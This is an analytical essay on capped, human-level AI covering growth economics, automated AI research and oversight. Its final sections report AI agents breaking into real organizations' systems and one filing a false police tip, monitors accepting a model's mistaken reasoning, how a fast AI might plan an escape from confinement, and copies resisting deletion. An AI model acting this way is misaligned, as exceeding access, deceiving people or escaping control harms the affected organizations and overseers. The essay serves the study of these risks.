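Economists measure this kind of dependence with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Hanson used a σ of 1, so unlimited machine labor would produce unlimited output even if a few jobs stayed human. When those jobs kept a weight of 0.05 in his model, growth fell only from 45% to about 31%. With σ below 1, every task is essential, and the tasks left to people limit total output.

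The arithmetic is simple when σ is 0.5. Let 95% of the economy's weight be on tasks that machines can do and 5% on tasks that stay human. Output is then

Y = 1 / (0.95/M + 0.05/H)

where M is the amount of machine tasks done and H the amount of human tasks, both equal to 1 at the start. Output therefore starts at 1 as well. If machines become unlimited, 0.95/M shrinks to nothing and output rises to 1/0.05, or 20. No further computing can raise it.

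That maximum assumes that H stays the same, but automation frees everyone who did the other 95% of the work. If workers had been spread evenly over all tasks and everyone freed moved to the remaining 5%, H would rise to 20 and output to 400. Erdil and Besiroglu let workers move this way in their calculation. Fewer would move in practice, because machines already do much of today's work and not every accountant can become an electrician.

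| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum if human input stays fixed | Maximum if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.7 | 1,100 times | 22,000 times |

Growth can be explosive for a time even if output has a strict maximum. At 30% a year, output rises 3.6-fold in about five years and 20-fold in about 11. If the 20-fold rise takes 50 years instead, growth averages 6% a year, which would be extraordinary but well short of explosive.

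Much therefore depends on σ, whose value is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, chose 0.3, which is also the average estimate in a review of earlier research on capital and labor. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87. Jones and Tonetti argue that all such estimates are upper limits for single tasks, because a firm that replaces workers with machines is usually also automating new tasks. They also note that since the 1970s the number of transistors on a chip has grown about 50-million-fold, but the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should be spending a growing share of their money on it.

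Jones and Tonetti built a model in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation. If machines improve as they have in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If every industry instead starts to progress like the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

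These forecasts depend on how fast automation happened in the past, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and date their automation. They estimate that in private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT's dates imply, that minimum gap falls to 0.1 points. The slow scenario is therefore better read as an illustration of how weak links work than as a forecast accurate to the nearest percentage point.

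*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), from the blog Bayesian Investor, accepted much of this reasoning but predicted growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expected automation to come earlier than Jones did. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributed most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. AI researchers tend to assume that machines will soon do the last few tasks as well, while economists have seen two centuries of automation leave some tasks to people.

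Restrepo instead argues that work can stay human without being a weak link. Some tasks are bottlenecks that growth cannot do without, and others are supplementary. If people still prefer human actors after machines have taken over farming, power generation and research, theater will not hold back the rest of the economy. Restrepo also suggests that much of today's work may never be automated because it is not important enough to justify the computing (Fortune, 2026). By this argument, the 5% of tasks that remain human would limit output only if they included bottlenecks.

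Human-bounded AI might create its own weak link if it requires human supervision. Conjecture wanted a person in the loop. If human approval is an essential task with a weight of 5%, unlimited AI labor raises output at most 20-fold for a fixed number of supervisors. Moving displaced workers into supervision would raise that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a more restrictive case, in which people still do a quarter of all tasks because of safety concerns and σ is about a third. Output could then rise at most eightfold, even if every displaced worker moved into those tasks, and they think this could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

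### Office work alone, or robots too

A language model can write a contract but not rewire a house. Many growth models omit this difference because they treat labor as a single input, but if AI can do only cognitive work, physical work remains a very large bottleneck on growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimated how much cognitive automation alone could add to output. Labor receives about two-thirds of national income, and they assumed that half of that share pays for work a person could do remotely at a computer. Unlimited free labor for such work would raise output by under a fifth if σ is 0.3, or by half if σ is 0.5. These estimates assume that the displaced office workers do no other work. If they all took up physical work instead, output would double with σ at 0.5, because twice as many people would be doing the tasks that computers can't.

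Cognitive AI might still start a growth explosion by improving technology. Suppose tasks substitute for one another easily enough that each type of input keeps a constant share of income. Capital now receives about a third of income, and automating office work would add another third, raising β to about 0.67. Adding λ/φ, which is 0.32, gives a total of 0.99, just below the threshold of 1 at which growth begins to accelerate. A small error in either estimate would change the answer, and an explosion would be less likely if tasks substituted less easily (a lower σ). This calculation also assumes that AI can do all research, including laboratory work. Automating research alone would leave β at about a third and the total well below 1.

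Robots would take the economy past the threshold, but Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 figure excludes the cost of robots. They mention industrial robots at about $100,000 each. If half of all AI workers needed one, the average cost would be $65,000, and people would have to save 56% of output for growth to reach 30%. At $20,000 a robot, they would have to save 29%. Prices usually fall as factories make more of a product, so $20,000 may eventually be realistic, but growth would be slower in the early years of automation.

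| Model | Work that machines take over | Need for robots | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Any job | Yes | 45% growth a year |
| Aghion and colleagues, production | All production of goods | Yes | Growth keeps rising |
| Aghion and colleagues, research | All research | In laboratories | Infinite output, if ideas get harder to find only slowly |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Most or all jobs | Yes, but at no cost | Over 30% if an AI worker is cheap enough |
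| Restrepo | All essential work | Yes, for physical work | Growth follows computing power |
| Jones and Tonetti, office work | Cognitive tasks | No | Output rises once, by under a fifth |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | Nearly all tasks | Yes | Nearly 10% growth by 2040 |

So the models that predict the highest growth describe machines that can do physical work as well as think. A human-bounded AI that exists only as software probably cannot pass the economic test until somebody builds cheap robots for it. It could help engineers design them, since that is largely cognitive work, but testing and manufacturing them would take time.

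### Energy, regulation and slow adoption

Even a fully automated economy needs land, energy and materials. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that sunlight reaching Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and that buildings and cities cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. Output growing by 30% a year would rise a hundredfold in about 18 years, so these limits would allow more than a decade of explosive growth even if nobody learned to use land or energy more efficiently.

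This reply addresses how large the economy could become but not how fast people could build it. A power station takes years to plan and construct, and better engineers would not make its concrete set faster. The best precedent is China, which grew by about 10% a year for decades and by about 15% in its best year. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that best rate. Erdil and Besiroglu thought this possible if AI helped build the factories. Using past accelerations, they roughly estimated a 40% chance that some new limit would prevent a tenfold speed-up, but judged the real chance to be substantially lower. They leave open how much of the delay in construction comes from a labor shortage, which AI could relieve, and how much comes from physical processes.

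Governments could also slow growth by limiting how much computing developers use for training, or by requiring a human judge in every courtroom. Such rules would have to hold in most large economies for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of much of its machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but people smuggled out machines, blueprints and craftsmen until Parliament repealed the laws. The comparison is imperfect because England wanted to keep a profitable technology to itself, while a government worried about safety would also restrict its own industry. Nuclear power suggests that governments can hold back a useful technology for a long time when voters fear it. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be harder to restrain because it offers larger profits and perhaps an overwhelming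 military advantage.

Businesses may be slow to adopt AI. If automation multiplied output by 10,000 over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu considered 30 to 40 years the longest plausible delay. Over 40 years, growth would average 26%, still just below the threshold.

The fastest growth would come late, however, which can't be seen from an average. In the weak-link formula with σ at 0.5 and fixed human input, if machines take over 1% of the original tasks each year, output rises by 1% in the first year and by 10% in the 90th, when the human share falls from 11% to 10% of tasks. Growth first exceeds 30% in the 97th year, as the share falls from 4% to 3%, and output doubles in the 99th. Slow adoption therefore delays explosive growth but does not rule it out, provided that machines eventually do nearly everything. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic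 Future*, likewise expects large gains only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

After weighing these objections, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. That seems reasonable for AI that can eventually do physical as well as cognitive work, but too high for software that can only do work on a computer.

### American productivity in 2026

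Explosive growth has not begun in the United States. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour worked outside farming grew at a pace that would add 3.6% over a year, according to official figures reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*. Quarterly figures vary a lot, however, and the increase over the full year to the third quarter was 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. At that rate, output per hour takes 33 years to double.

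The yearly figure is very close to the historical trend. American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, as Jones notes in the journal version of his essay *AI and Our Economic Future*. Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario begins with growth of 4.2%. That figure measures output per person instead of output per hour, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the whole economy is not yet progressing like the computer industry.

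Manufacturing productivity rose at an annualized rate of only 0.3% in the third quarter. Economists would expect this figure to reflect any large-scale replacement of factory labor by robots. The weak growth is what one would expect if AI had so far changed office work much more than physical work, but one quarter is too short to establish that, and the official release gave no causes.

Some of AI's benefits may not appear in economic statistics. A free chatbot that answers a medical question adds little to measured output, even if it saves the user a visit to a doctor. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an estimate that counting free online content would have raised American growth by 0.03 percentage points a year between 1995 and 2014. AI's unmeasured effect might be larger, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger for growth of 30% a year to go unmeasured.

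Ordinary growth in 2026 is only weak evidence against explosive growth later, because the models assume AI that can do nearly all human work. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index still fell short of professionals on more than half of its freelance projects. If weak links matter as much as Jones thinks, growth would also look ordinary until automation was almost complete. The theory of explosive growth is therefore hard to test in advance, since both its supporters and its critics can explain a productivity figure of 2.1%. Rapid gains in construction, care work or manufacturing would be more informative than further gains in software.

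### If every country had explosive growth

If a country's economy grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world's grew by 3%, its size relative to the rest would increase about tenfold in a decade. The country could then outspend every rival on research, weapons and chips, and might be able to impose terms on other AI developers. Such growth would clearly matter strategically, for better or worse.

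If every country's economy grew by 30% a year, the world economy would be almost 14 times as large after ten years, but the countries' relative sizes would stay the same. Developers of unbounded systems would be richer too, so the extra wealth would help safety only if people spent a larger share of it on safety, or if a lack of money had been holding back safety research but not rival projects.

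Universal growth would also give governments less time to respond to changes. At current rates, the world economy grows by about a third during the ten years it can take to negotiate a treaty. With explosive growth, it would become 14 times as large in that time, and there would be far more data centers to inspect. Laws, elections and international negotiations are also bottlenecks, and faster growth in the rest of the economy does little to speed them up.

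Explosive growth in every country would matter strategically because it would change how the transition to advanced AI turned out, but it could easily make the outcome worse. Restrepo suggests that computing power might go to work critical for future progress, including reducing existential risks. However, nothing in the growth models makes investors choose that work over more profitable uses.

Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner, because raising output requires machines to improve almost every link, whereas an attacker needs to break only one. Jones gives the example of a bad actor using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. A cap at human-level competence would rule out that AI, but governments could still face attacks by large numbers of capped systems long before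 automation had made their countries rich enough to pay for better defenses.

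## How much faster human-level AI could do AI research

In most of the models that predict explosive growth, the growth requires robots as well as software. AI research doesn't require robots, because researchers work at computers and test their ideas on chips their company already has. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) divide the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results, and think AI could help with all four.

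AI research may also suit a human-level system. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that the field advances mostly when people enlarge a system that works, see what breaks and fix it, and only occasionally through an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He thinks AI cannot yet invent such ideas and may not need to. He puts the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028 at over 60%. Human researchers brought AI most of the way to its present state, so human-level thought is enough for much of this work, though nobody knows whether it is enough to solve alignment.

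Research done by human-bounded AI could help others build AI that exceeds the bound. A training method that needs only a tenth of the computing power to reach a given level of competence also produces a more competent system when used with the full amount. A developer could use the method only to run more capped copies, but anyone else who learned it could use it to build an unbounded system. Restricting the copies to safety research would help only partly, because safety research can also make AI more useful. Training models on human feedback, for example, began largely as alignment research and then made chatbots good enough to sell.

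### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland estimate the effect of automated researchers by comparing three imaginary AI companies. Each has the same total computing power, equal to 10 million H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
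| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | A leading company after rapid hiring | The world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp's AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they fit 50 years of work into one calendar year. The company has 10 million chips, as NormalCorp does, but the chips are 50 times slower relative to its researchers, so they count as 200,000.

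Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies working time by the same factor of 50 and staff by a larger factor, so it should speed up algorithmic progress at least roughly tenfold. Greenblatt's best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why this step would matter so much less than the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp.

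Greenblatt and Lifland assume a heavy penalty for parallelization. In their figures, output grows roughly as the number of employees to the power of 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees, and to the power of 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. In that upper range, 50 times as many researchers do only about 3.2 times as much, so most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock and some allowance for better coordination, so hour for hour, the copies think at most about 17 times as fast as a person.

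Greenblatt and Lifland concede several reasons why the two steps may not be symmetrical. A week is an awkwardly short time for people to start and finish anything. Losing its few outstanding researchers may hurt SlowCorp more than having 200,000 of them helps AutomatedCorp. Companies also try to balance their spending on staff and chips, and upsetting that balance in either direction may do harm. Similarly, a wheat farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but one with a hundred times as much gains little. Greenblatt doubts that this last point matters much, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 and remained useful throughout.

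A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a more damaging objection. SlowCorp would struggle partly because nobody has developed methods for a company with 625,000 chips per researcher. If the field had always worked with that ratio, it would have automated more of its experiments and learned to train large models in a day. Some of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from unfamiliarity, which is not evidence about the benefits of faster researchers. Another commenter thought that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and expected a speed-up closer to 10 than 20. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that AutomatedCorp has overcome this lack of variety among its copies.

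AutomatedCorp's researchers are human-bounded if the cap is the best living expert in each one's field. The example suggests that capped AI could still have a very large effect on AI research. But AutomatedCorp does 10 million person-years of work a year, far more than any company could hire people to do, and critics of human-bounded AI doubt that the cap keeps AI safe at this scale.

### Researchers short of chips

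The main reason to expect a smaller speed-up is that AutomatedCorp's researchers have only one chip each, so they may have thousands of ideas and no way to test most of them. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between researchers and computing power. If σ is high, careful thought can replace many experiments. If it is near zero, each experiment needs a fixed amount of both, so extra researchers don't help without more computing power.

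The table shows how much the result depends on σ. It weights researchers and computing power equally and holds computing power constant. Effective labor rises 160-fold, which is AutomatedCorp's 50-fold speed multiplied by 3.2 for its larger staff, excluding any gain in quality.

| Elasticity, σ | Research speed-up | Limit with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | None | None |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
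| 0.8 | 6 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 13 times | No limit |
| 2.6 | 56 times | No limit |

In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from about a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They got about 2.6 when they counted all the computing power used for research, and about zero when they counted how many experiments near the size of the largest models that computing power could support. Total computing power grew enormously over the decade, but so did the largest models, so the number of near-full-size experiments a company could run grew much less. The data are not enough to determine which measure is right. They also come from only four companies, none of which had a labor surplus close to AutomatedCorp's.

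The disagreement is about whether small experiments can be used to predict how large models will behave. A commenter on the three companies pointed out that reasoning models could hardly have come from experiments on models the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because such models were too weak to learn to reason. One reply was that a company with fast researchers could aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments near that size. It might train that model with a thousandth of the computation, a loss equal to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress at the present pace. If its researchers made progress even five times as fast, they would make up the loss within a year.

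A company short of chips also gains by choosing its experiments better. That depends on how skilled its AI is rather than how many copies it runs, so a cap on competence could limit progress most here.

### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. It uses eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as selecting training text and making models resist hostile prompts. To separate judgment from programming skill, the model under test only describes experiments, and a second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it on a single H100. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of H100 time or 120 hours overall.

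Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked under the same limits and with the same programming model. The best human attempt at each task was the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needed 20 chip-hours to reach a score and a model needs 10, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The quality of the final results, regardless of how much computing they took, has kept doubling every 14.6 months, so the recent gains are mostly in reaching good results sooner.

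TasteVal somewhat supports Clark's view that AI research rarely needs radical ideas. None of the 540 final submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' submissions, 72% of which combined published methods. A 40-hour contest is unlikely to produce an idea as radical as the transformer, but by this measure, holding a system at human level would not make it less original.

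AutomatedCorp's researchers would have a great deal of time to think between experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of extra thinking by making Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or its current experiment had finished. It then used computing power 1.38 times as efficiently as before, at 53% higher total cost. The 95% interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the result is consistent with no gain. Extra thinking can probably replace some experiments, but this result isn't evidence that 50 times as much thinking would replace most of them.

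If a developer capped this skill at the level of the human experts, the multiplier would stay at about 1, and the capped system would need 2.3 times as much chip time as Opus 5.5 to get the same result. If the three-month doubling continued for a year, the capped system would need about 37 times as much chip time as the best model at that point.

The cap would also block one route to runaway progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model, the probability that better research judgment alone would make AI progress accelerate without end rose from 51% to 88%. That result assumes that judgment keeps improving far past the human level, which the cap would prevent. A human-bounded system could still speed up research by being fast, cheap and numerous.

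Jaffe and Sherburn designed tasks with quick, reliable scores, which real research often lacks. When they hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant, and the experts Opus was compared with had seen their scores, but one would expect a drop.

### Research without outside feedback

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that poor feedback could send AI research in the wrong direction. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being reliable once people make it their target. Reed thinks AI systems become good at what they can practice. AI companies have plenty of code for them to practice on, but only descriptions and advice for most other work. AI systems doing research inside a data center would have to judge new models by tests, and the scores could rise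 much faster than real ability. Reed cites a finding that human programmers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test.

Reed thinks better simulations would not solve the problem, because nobody can simulate preferences that customers reveal only by buying things. Building a system that learns quickly once it leaves the data center would not be enough either, because its designers would need varied real problems to find out which learning method works.

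Progress on practical work is some evidence against this argument. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen very fast, although its projects go well beyond coding. But companies were meanwhile selling their models to the public and could learn from how people used them, so the scores don't show what would happen if research were cut off from the world.

Even if Reed is right, a company can measure inside its own data center whether a model has become cheaper or faster. Those are the improvements that a developer of human-bounded AI can use without raising its capability ceiling. Reed's argument applies more strongly to alignment research. Chan and colleagues warn that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehavior. There is no clear way to score even the choice of safety projects. Anthropic built a test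 from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, and estimates that human researchers agree with the test's preferred answers 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a real laboratory comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

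The public estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

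In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress requires about ten times as much research labor. Models improve through better algorithms and more training computation, so if only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Discovering algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not grow faster, labor must rise by the square of the algorithmic speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra's estimate is higher than this because new ideas also become harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure of about 12 times.

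Cotra compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved it by hiring any number of people. If Cotra is right, this counts against premise 2 of the dilemma, that a small-scale capped system adds little that hiring would not. By the same rule, improving algorithms 20 times as fast would take about 400 times the labor. The speed and number of AutomatedCorp's researchers supply about 160 times, so their quality would have to make up the difference.

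AI may explain less of the acceleration than METR thought. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. But experiments need computing power too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will buy more chips to test their ideas, and that counting those chips reduces AI's share of the acceleration to under 50%. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the gain.

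However, some forecasters had expected a much smaller speedup. Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Anthropic's models have no designed ceiling, so METR's figures do not measure what a capped system would achieve. The models are better than the best humans at some skills and worse than a competent employee at others, and nobody knows which skills produced the speed-up. But they made a large difference without matching people at everything, so an AI with human-level competence in every skill would probably speed up AI research considerably.

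It is much less clear whether that would be good for safety. In the earlier illustration, safety methods needed 20 years of work and a dangerous system was ten years away, so doubling the pace of safety research was just enough. But the doubling METR measured was in model capabilities. Unless safety research sped up at least as much, AI assistance left it further behind.

Anthropic has an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the threshold. A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed its threshold would struggle to know when to stop, and so to hold the model at human level.

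## Whether speed and scale break the safety bound

Even if a developer holds every copy at human level in every skill, safety still depends on how the developer runs them. Conjecture wanted systems that were as safe as people, and for the same reasons. The full claim has five steps.

1. People are safe enough to work with in conditions that other people know well.
2. In those conditions, the system behaves as a person would.
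3. Therefore the system is safe enough in those conditions.
4. Its operators keep it in those conditions.
5. Therefore the system is safe enough as its operators run it.

Speed and scale mainly threaten step 4, which Conjecture left to "a careful user". Its systems would let users stay within the human range but would not force them to. Our experience of working with people, who think at ordinary speed for a few decades, does not cover working with a thousand copies of one person at 50 times the speed, even if each copy reasons exactly as that person does.

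Step 2 is doubtful even for one slow copy. In a footnote, Conjecture noted that laws are written for people who have emotional, cultural and self-preserving limits as well as limited ability. But in the same post, it expected engineers to leave most emotions, values and desires out of the system. A clerk who thinks of stealing usually fears prison. An emulation without fear would not be deterred, though without greed it would also have less reason to steal. So it could reason like the clerk and still respond differently to the same safeguards.

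### Swapping people for emulations

Conjecture requires that emulations could replace the people in any scheme without much changing how the scheme behaves. This requirement also tests step 2. The company called it a good litmus test for whether builders have made a real emulation or only a slightly fancier unaligned AGI.

A bank that requires two officers to approve every large payment could replace one of them with an emulation and see whether it approves the same payments, asks the same questions and makes the same kinds of mistake as that officer. This is a practical test, much like checking that the chess program Maia plays the moves a club player would.

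Replacing either officer alone passes the test, but replacing both with identical copies of an AI can break the scheme. Suppose each person misses 5% of forged invoices, and their errors are independent. A forgery then gets past both only 0.25% of the time. Two identical copies that also miss 5% and have the same information would miss the same forgeries, so 5% would get through, 20 times as many.

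The test also requires a job that humans already do, so that the AI copies can be compared with human staff. There is no human record to compare with a thousand AI payment officers that each think 50 times as fast as a person. The test can therefore support the safety bound for copies that replace existing staff, but it provides little evidence about safety at the larger scale where capped AI is most likely to matter.

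### More work than anyone can read

Most human institutions assume that somebody can check the work. Let r be the hours a person needs to check what one copy produces in an hour at human speed. For a page that takes an hour to write and six minutes to check, r is 0.1. Suppose an overseer works 2,000 hours a year and is responsible for n copies, which run day and night at speed s. For each hour on duty, the overseer then has

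n × s × r × 8,760 / 2,000

hours of reading to do.

Checking the reasoning as well as the finished page takes much longer. Epoch AI estimates that people think at about 380 words a minute, while an average reader reads 250. Reading an hour of thought would take about an hour and a half, so r would be about 1.5.

| Copies per overseer | Speed | Hours of finished work to read per hour on duty | Hours of full reasoning to read | Share of finished work the overseer can read |
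|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 7 | All |
| 10 | 1 | 4.4 | 67 | 23% |
| 10 | 10 | 44 | 670 | 2.3% |
| 100 | 50 | 2,200 | 33,000 | 1 page in 2,200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 440,000 | 6.7 million | 1 page in 440,000 |

One overseer can keep up with the finished work of about two copies running at human speed. Reading all of a single copy's reasoning would take a staff of seven. A million copies at 10 times human speed, the low end of what Amodei describes, would need about 4.4 million full-time readers for their finished work alone, or a million if the 10 times figure already counts work done on nights and weekends.

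Overseers can read a random sample instead. In the third row of the table, an overseer who reads 2.3% of the pages has a 90% chance of catching a fault that appears on 100 of them, but only a 2.3% chance of catching one that appears once. Sampling therefore works well for faults that recur often but poorly for a single act that does lasting damage, such as copying the system to an outside server.

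Several incidents in 2026 show that a company may not check what its agents have done until months later. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs, and it found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organizations' systems, the earliest in April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had reached two of the organizations, and neither had noticed the break-in. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed.

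Two other incidents had similar delays. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare statistics service on June 18. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August and told the government on September 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company apologized for its handling of the case in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic told the police in October, and they found the tip in their website's spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

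These incidents are evidence about review rather than about capped systems, because none of the models was capped. Anthropic began its search on July 23 and had found all three of the first incidents by the next day, so the records had gone unexamined mainly because nobody was looking for this problem, not because there was too much to read. But an eight-week delay becomes more serious as systems get faster. At 50 times human speed, a system does almost eight years of thinking in that time.

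AI can do much of the reading. After the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Reviewing the flagged transcripts by hand, at six minutes each, would have taken 460 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

However, an AI reviewer may accept the same bad reasoning as the system it reviews. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic tested monitors that read models' written reasoning after the event, they accepted this reasoning and missed the incident. Newer monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen caught it reliably. Reviewing actions therefore seems more useful here than reading explanations, which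 counts against a proposal that relies on people following a system's reasoning.

### A prisoner who thinks faster than the guards

In the early 1990s the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their output and use it safely. Vinge thought this impractical even if the machines were superhuman only in speed. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his masters and so would have years of subjective time to find a way out.

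At that ratio, a year for the prisoner is 32 seconds for the guards. A guard who spends ten seconds reading a message gives the prisoner almost four months to plan the next one. At 50 times human speed, the advantage is far smaller but still considerable. If the guards leave on Friday evening and return on Monday morning, the prisoner has about 18 weeks to think.

Vinge's argument is persuasive where escape depends on planning. The three men who disappeared from Alcatraz in 1962 took about six months to widen the vents in their cells because they could dig only when guards were not watching. A captive program that can probe its own computer would do the equivalent work at its own speed. But if it can escape only by persuading a guard, it has to wait for the guard to reply.

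More time also does not guarantee escape, as many prisoners serve 30 years without finding a way out. If a sealed machine can send out only one bit, to report whether a proof is valid, a fast mind inside it can send out no more than a slow one. But most of the reason for having a human-level assistant is that people can talk to it, which this arrangement prevents. For a system that talks freely with its users, Vinge's worry seems right at very high speeds and uncertain at the 10 to 100 times human speed that Amodei expects.

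Confining an AI matters only if it wants to escape, and running for long enough could change what it wants. At 50 times human speed, a mind goes through a century in two years, and at 1,000 times in 37 days. The longest human life on record lasted 122 years, so nobody has observed a human mind after 200 years. Conjecture concedes that human thinking may not hold up far outside familiar conditions, and a 200-year life would be far outside them.

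A mind could become unreliable long before it has run for a century. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic took the results the model had seen during its run and showed them one at a time to fresh instances that had not read the rest. These instances were much more likely to recognize a real system. This suggests that a system's earlier thinking can keep it from correcting a mistake, although the runs in these incidents lasted only about 10 to 34 hours and the model was not an emulation of a person.

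### Copies that act as one organism

Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers what happens when an economy runs on copies of simulated human brains. Shulman calls a group of related copies a superorganism if each is ready to sacrifice itself for their shared aims. Unlike human employees, ants and the cells of a body cooperate in roughly this way.

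Copies that were willing to be deleted would be more productive. An operator could save a worker's state at peak alertness, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. No copy would be tired or bored. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. An operator could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best and delete the rest. Copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to avoid both practices.

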